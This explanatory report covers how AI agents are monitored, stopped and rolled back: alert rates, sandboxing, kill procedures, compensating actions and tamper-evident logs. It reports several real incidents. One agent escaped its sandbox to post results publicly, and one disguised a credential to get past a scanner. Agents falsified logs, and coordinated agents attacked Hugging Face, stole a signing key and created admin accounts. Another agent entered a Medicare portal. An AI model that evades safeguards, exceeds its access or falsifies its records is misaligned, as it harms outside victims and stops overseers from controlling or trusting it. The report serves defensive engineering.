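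The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on the assumed harm rate. If one run in 100 were harmful and the monitor wrongly stopped 5 per cent of harmless runs, about 17 per cent of alerts would be real. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful, the monitor could wrongly stop no more than one harmless run in 10,000 for half the alerts to be real.

A monitor's error rate per action can also look better than it is, because errors add up over a run. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, a run of 100 reviewed actions has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false stop.

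For this reason, a refusal shouldn't always go to a person. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually either finds a safer way or asks the user to approve the action. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approvals, and if no user is present, the process ends. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

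### More approvals or a smaller environment?

Supporters of human approval can argue that people know things a monitor doesn't. The manager knows whether the clients have already heard about the 12 machines, which the agent's session may not mention. She is also accountable to the firm for the page. On the ambiguous tasks where the classifier did badly, a single question to the user could settle the matter. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

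Mehta and Agarwal argue for restricting the environment, based on their year with Azure SRE Agent. If every meaningful action needs approval, they write, the person is "still operating the system one click at a time." They do accept review for irreversible, high-consequence actions. A restriction also works as well on the thousandth action as on the first, which isn't true of a tired reviewer. In the OpenAI snapshot, the sandbox removed far more decisions than the reviewing agent did.

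Restrictions have drawbacks. Anthropic notes that a sandbox needs new configuration for each new capability and that network access weakens its isolation. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer at the sandbox's edge can't check what happens inside. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, found that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and AI reviewers that offer little transparency or control. Tighter restrictions leave fewer decisions to users and AI reviewers but don't improve the decisions that remain.

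The two camps mainly disagree about how many actions are consequential enough to need a person. The evidence on prompts favours a short list. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a workable approach where low-risk actions inside a bounded environment go ahead freely and higher-risk ones stop for review. For the status report, the agent could work in a folder that holds only the notes and the task list, and edit its draft without asking. The manager would only decide whether to publish the finished page. If she wants the page to include the number of new machines, she can type it in herself.

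## Can a running agent be stopped and its effects undone?

Suppose the manager sees stock figures appear in the draft and closes the chat window. The model gets no more input from that session, so it can't propose another step. But work it has already started may continue:

- A program the agent launched may outlive the harness. In tests by Li and colleagues, a coding agent could report a task as stopped while its process was still running.
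- A job the agent gave to the computer's scheduler will start at its set time, with or without the harness.
- A sub-agent may be running its own loop, possibly on another machine.
- A credential stays valid until it expires or someone revokes it.
- A request the agent has already sent is on another company's server.

Revoking the agent's credentials wouldn't end all of this either, because revocation doesn't stop work already under way, as OpenAI points out in its guide for corporate security teams. A program that is changing local files, for example, would carry on.

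### The steps of a complete stop

A complete stop needs six steps, roughly in this order:

1. Refuse new grants. Otherwise the agent can replace each credential as soon as someone revokes it.
2. Revoke the credentials already issued, including those of sub-agents.
3. Cut network access, in case some service still accepts an old credential.
4. Suspend all the agent's processes as a group. If an administrator stops them one by one, the remaining ones can start replacements.
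5. Preserve the evidence, before any repair overwrites it.
6. Resume the work or roll it back, once someone knows what went wrong.

A system could automate the first four steps and run them almost simultaneously. If the inventory is already being sent out, the system shouldn't wait for a slow reply from the identity service before cutting the network connection.

| Step | What existing systems can do | Where they fall short |
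|---|---|---|
| Refuse new grants | Identity services can disable an agent's account | Sub-agents with separate accounts need separate action |
| Revoke credentials | Many services support revocation | Some accept a signed token until it expires |
| Cut network access | Firewalls and sandbox proxies can block traffic | A rule for new connections may leave open ones alone |
| Suspend processes | Linux can freeze a group of processes, and a hypervisor can pause a virtual machine | Work on other machines continues |
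| Preserve evidence | A virtual machine snapshot can save memory as well as files | Killing a process destroys its memory |
| Resume or roll back | Some coding agents can restore earlier code and conversation | This doesn't reverse changes at outside services |

Linux can freeze a set of processes together using a kernel feature called control groups. A new process normally joins its parent's group, so one command can freeze the agent and everything it started. A job the agent scheduled is not frozen, because the scheduler starts it. If the agent has its own account, an administrator can find such jobs by searching for that account's name.

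Agent products lag behind the kernel in suspending live runs. Li and colleagues examined five products and found none that documented a way to do it. Several can resume a saved session, but all three coding agents that Li and colleagues tested accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user. If a firm stops an agent because of the supplier's email, resuming the session could therefore bring back the same instruction, unless the firm keeps the saved transcript where the agent can't write to it.

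### Three ways to undo work

A snapshot records the state of a disk or a virtual machine at one moment. Many systems avoid copying everything by keeping the old version of each block of data when a program changes it. If the agent damages the project folder, restoring a snapshot from before the task brings back every file. Restoring it also erases other people's changes since then, such as a colleague's edit to the task list. A disposable file layer like Tether's avoids this loss.

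A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. A database keeps the changes provisional until the program commits them, and discards them if the program stops first. Li and colleagues list transactions among the protections that agents lack. An agent can use the transactions of a single database, but these don't cover an email or a booking with another firm. During a long transaction, other users may also have to wait for records the agent has changed but not committed.

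Once a change has taken effect, the remaining option is a compensating action, a new action that counteracts the old one, such as a refund. Someone has to define a compensation for each kind of action beforehand. If the agent has completed actions a₁ to aₖ, and cᵢ is the compensation for aᵢ, the system normally runs

cₖ, …, c₂, c₁

Suppose the agent books a delivery, enters it in the firm's calendar and puts the date on the clients' page. To undo this, the system restores the page, deletes the calendar entry and then cancels the booking. Because it works in reverse order, clients never see a date for a delivery that the firm has already cancelled. Cancelling requires the booking number, so a file rollback must not erase it. The cancellation can also fail, for instance if the supplier refuses it.

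The agent may also be stopped after it sends the booking but before the supplier replies. The firm then doesn't know whether the booking exists, and sending it again could produce two deliveries. A common remedy is to give each request a unique identifier so that the supplier's system can recognise a repeat. If the supplier doesn't support this, someone has to check with them.

### Effects that nobody can take back

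| Effect | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Edited a local file | Restore a snapshot | Copies that other programs made of the bad version |
| Changed a committed database record | Correct it | Decisions people based on the wrong record |
| Published a page | Take it down | Readers' copies |
| Revealed a password | Replace it | Anything an outsider did with it first |
| Sent the inventory to clients | Ask them to delete it | Their knowledge of the figures |

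OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harmless case in which a model's action could not be fully undone. OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public machine-learning contest only to the company's Slack. The model got around its sandbox and posted them on the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. If the submission had contained customer data, closing it would not have undone the disclosure either.

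Reading data can't be rolled back, because it changes nothing in the system that holds the data. OpenAI's corporate guide suggests assessing an agent by its maximum completed effect, the most consequential thing it can finish before another independent decision. If an agent edits a page for clients and a manager must approve publication, the maximum effect is an edited draft, provided the agent has no other way to send data out. If no approval is required, it is a published page that clients may already have read.

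### Stopping in the middle of an update

Stopping an agent can also cause damage. Suppose the agent replaces last week's report by deleting the old page and then uploading the new one, and a monitor raises a false alarm between the two steps. If the firm revokes the agent's access then, clients find no page, and the agent can't put the old one back. The firm needs a separate recovery account that keeps its access when the agent's is revoked.

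Freezing a program is less disruptive than killing it, since the program can later continue from the same point. But a frozen program keeps any database locks it holds, which may prevent other people from working, and outside services may close their connections to it.

Some of this harm is avoidable. The agent could upload the complete new page first and then switch the public address to it in one step, so that a stop at any point leaves clients with a working page. The harness could also let the current tool call finish and stop the agent before the next one. Waiting is reasonable when the alarm may be false, but not when the current call is sending out the inventory, so a firm needs both this kind of stop and an immediate one.

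OpenAI's guide recommends limiting automatic responses to containment steps that the firm has approved in advance and whose effects have clear limits, and leaving material or ambiguous cases to people. It also advises firms to practise stopping an agent before giving it broad autonomy, and to write down who responds and what has to happen before work resumes.

### Pausing on a sequence of actions

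The contest entry was one of several failures that led OpenAI to pause internal access to the model, which it had designed to work alone for very long periods. In another, a scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential, and the model disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it.

Each step of such a workaround can look acceptable, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of what it had done.

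Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no rates, and the model may act differently in a replay. One of the misses seems more serious than that. When its commands hung, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine. The attempt failed only because the command timed out. On a machine with other work in progress, it could have interrupted many updates at once.

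By 20 July 2026, several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI was still adjusting it to interrupt harmless work less often.

### Logs that an agent can't alter

Whoever decides whether to resume an agent or roll back its actions needs a reliable record of what it did. Li and colleagues count tamper-proof audit among the mechanisms that agent products lack, because agents largely write their own logs. For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied transcripts of OpenAI agents that wanted to hide how they had solved their tasks. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had successfully falsified the record, for example by making it show a different command from the one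 that ran. All the falsification METR found was small in scale.

The simplest protection is to send each log entry straight to another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent must not be able to reach that machine with any credential it might obtain.

A hash chain makes later changes detectable. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same string. For each log entry eᵢ, the system calculates

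hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

so every hash depends on all the entries before it. If someone deletes the entry in which the agent read the inventory, the hashes after it no longer match. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the system also has to send the latest hash regularly to a place the attacker can't reach. Comparing the log with that copy then reveals the change.

A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false when it was recorded, so it wouldn't have caught the falsified commands that METR found. Detecting them requires a second record that the agent doesn't control, such as a kernel monitor's list of the programs that actually ran.

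### The Hugging Face attack

The transcripts METR studied came from an incident that also shows how slow detection can be. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared service for installing software, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates, in Coordinated Universal Time:

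| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation, which they allow to continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI revokes the agents' credentials and takes the shared service offline |
| 7 July | Security evaluations resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
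| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents |

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began, by which time Hugging Face had disclosed it. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, a week before OpenAI started stopping them. METR doesn't know why so many runs ended together.

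On 5 July, OpenAI revoked credentials, took the service offline and preserved its storage, which are some of the steps in a complete stop. But it resumed the evaluations two days later, when the leaders of the response still didn't know about the message board or what it meant. A different team had noticed the board in May. The agents had internet access again within about a day.

On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempt to stop the evaluation. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created an administrator account. OpenAI deleted that account early the next morning, more than seven hours after it began stopping the runs.

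Revoking access was also harder than cancelling a list of credentials, because on 13 July agents had stolen the key that the shared service used to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents in a separate evaluation found material left over from the theft and used it to make a new credential. After such a theft, the operator has to replace the signing key too, or the agents can keep issuing themselves access.

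OpenAI blocked outgoing traffic from the affected research systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it had reported that the family of research models behind most of the attack was shut down, but it found another version of the model on 29 July and shut that down too. It is now building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload.

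### The Medicare portal

The delay was much longer when an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been asked to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November to reconstruct what followed.

The breach happened on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August, about eight weeks later, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the government agency Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

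OpenAI said the delay between discovering the breach and reporting it was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have notified the agency sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and Australia was considering mandatory reporting.

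Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and that Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the flaw went unreported for 12 weeks, so Services Australia didn't know to repair it.

### What a faster stop could have prevented

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the company's current monitoring, which reads the models' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This monitoring wasn't running on the evaluations involved. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Together, the monitoring and the rule could have stopped the attack before it started.

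That estimate deserves some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour, and METR's investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response or check its claims. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop an agent. They investigated the 27 June alert and let the evaluation continue. Ending that evaluation might not have prevented the attack, which came from runs that started in July. OpenAI would also have had to find the cause and fix it before starting more runs.

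The benefit is clearer for 19 July. If staff had received the alert at 12:03 and paused all the affected runs within 30 minutes, they would have acted about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. They would have had to pause several evaluations, which OpenAI's new tool is meant to make possible.

Stopping the agents during the attack could have limited the damage but not reversed it. Agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials, and had already replaced two when OpenAI contacted it, but it couldn't make the downloaded code private again. An alert one day before the breach might also have come too late for another victim, because on 9 July agents had already broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud provider.

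For the Medicare portal, even a 30-minute limit might have been too slow. According to Information Age's timeline, the breach happened at around 4 to 5 a.m. local time, so the agent may have opened the files before anyone could have finished assessing an alert. Preventing that would have required blocking the agent's request before it reached the portal or fixing the portal's flaw beforehand. Faster detection and a prompt phone call to Services Australia could still have let the agency start repairs in June instead of September.
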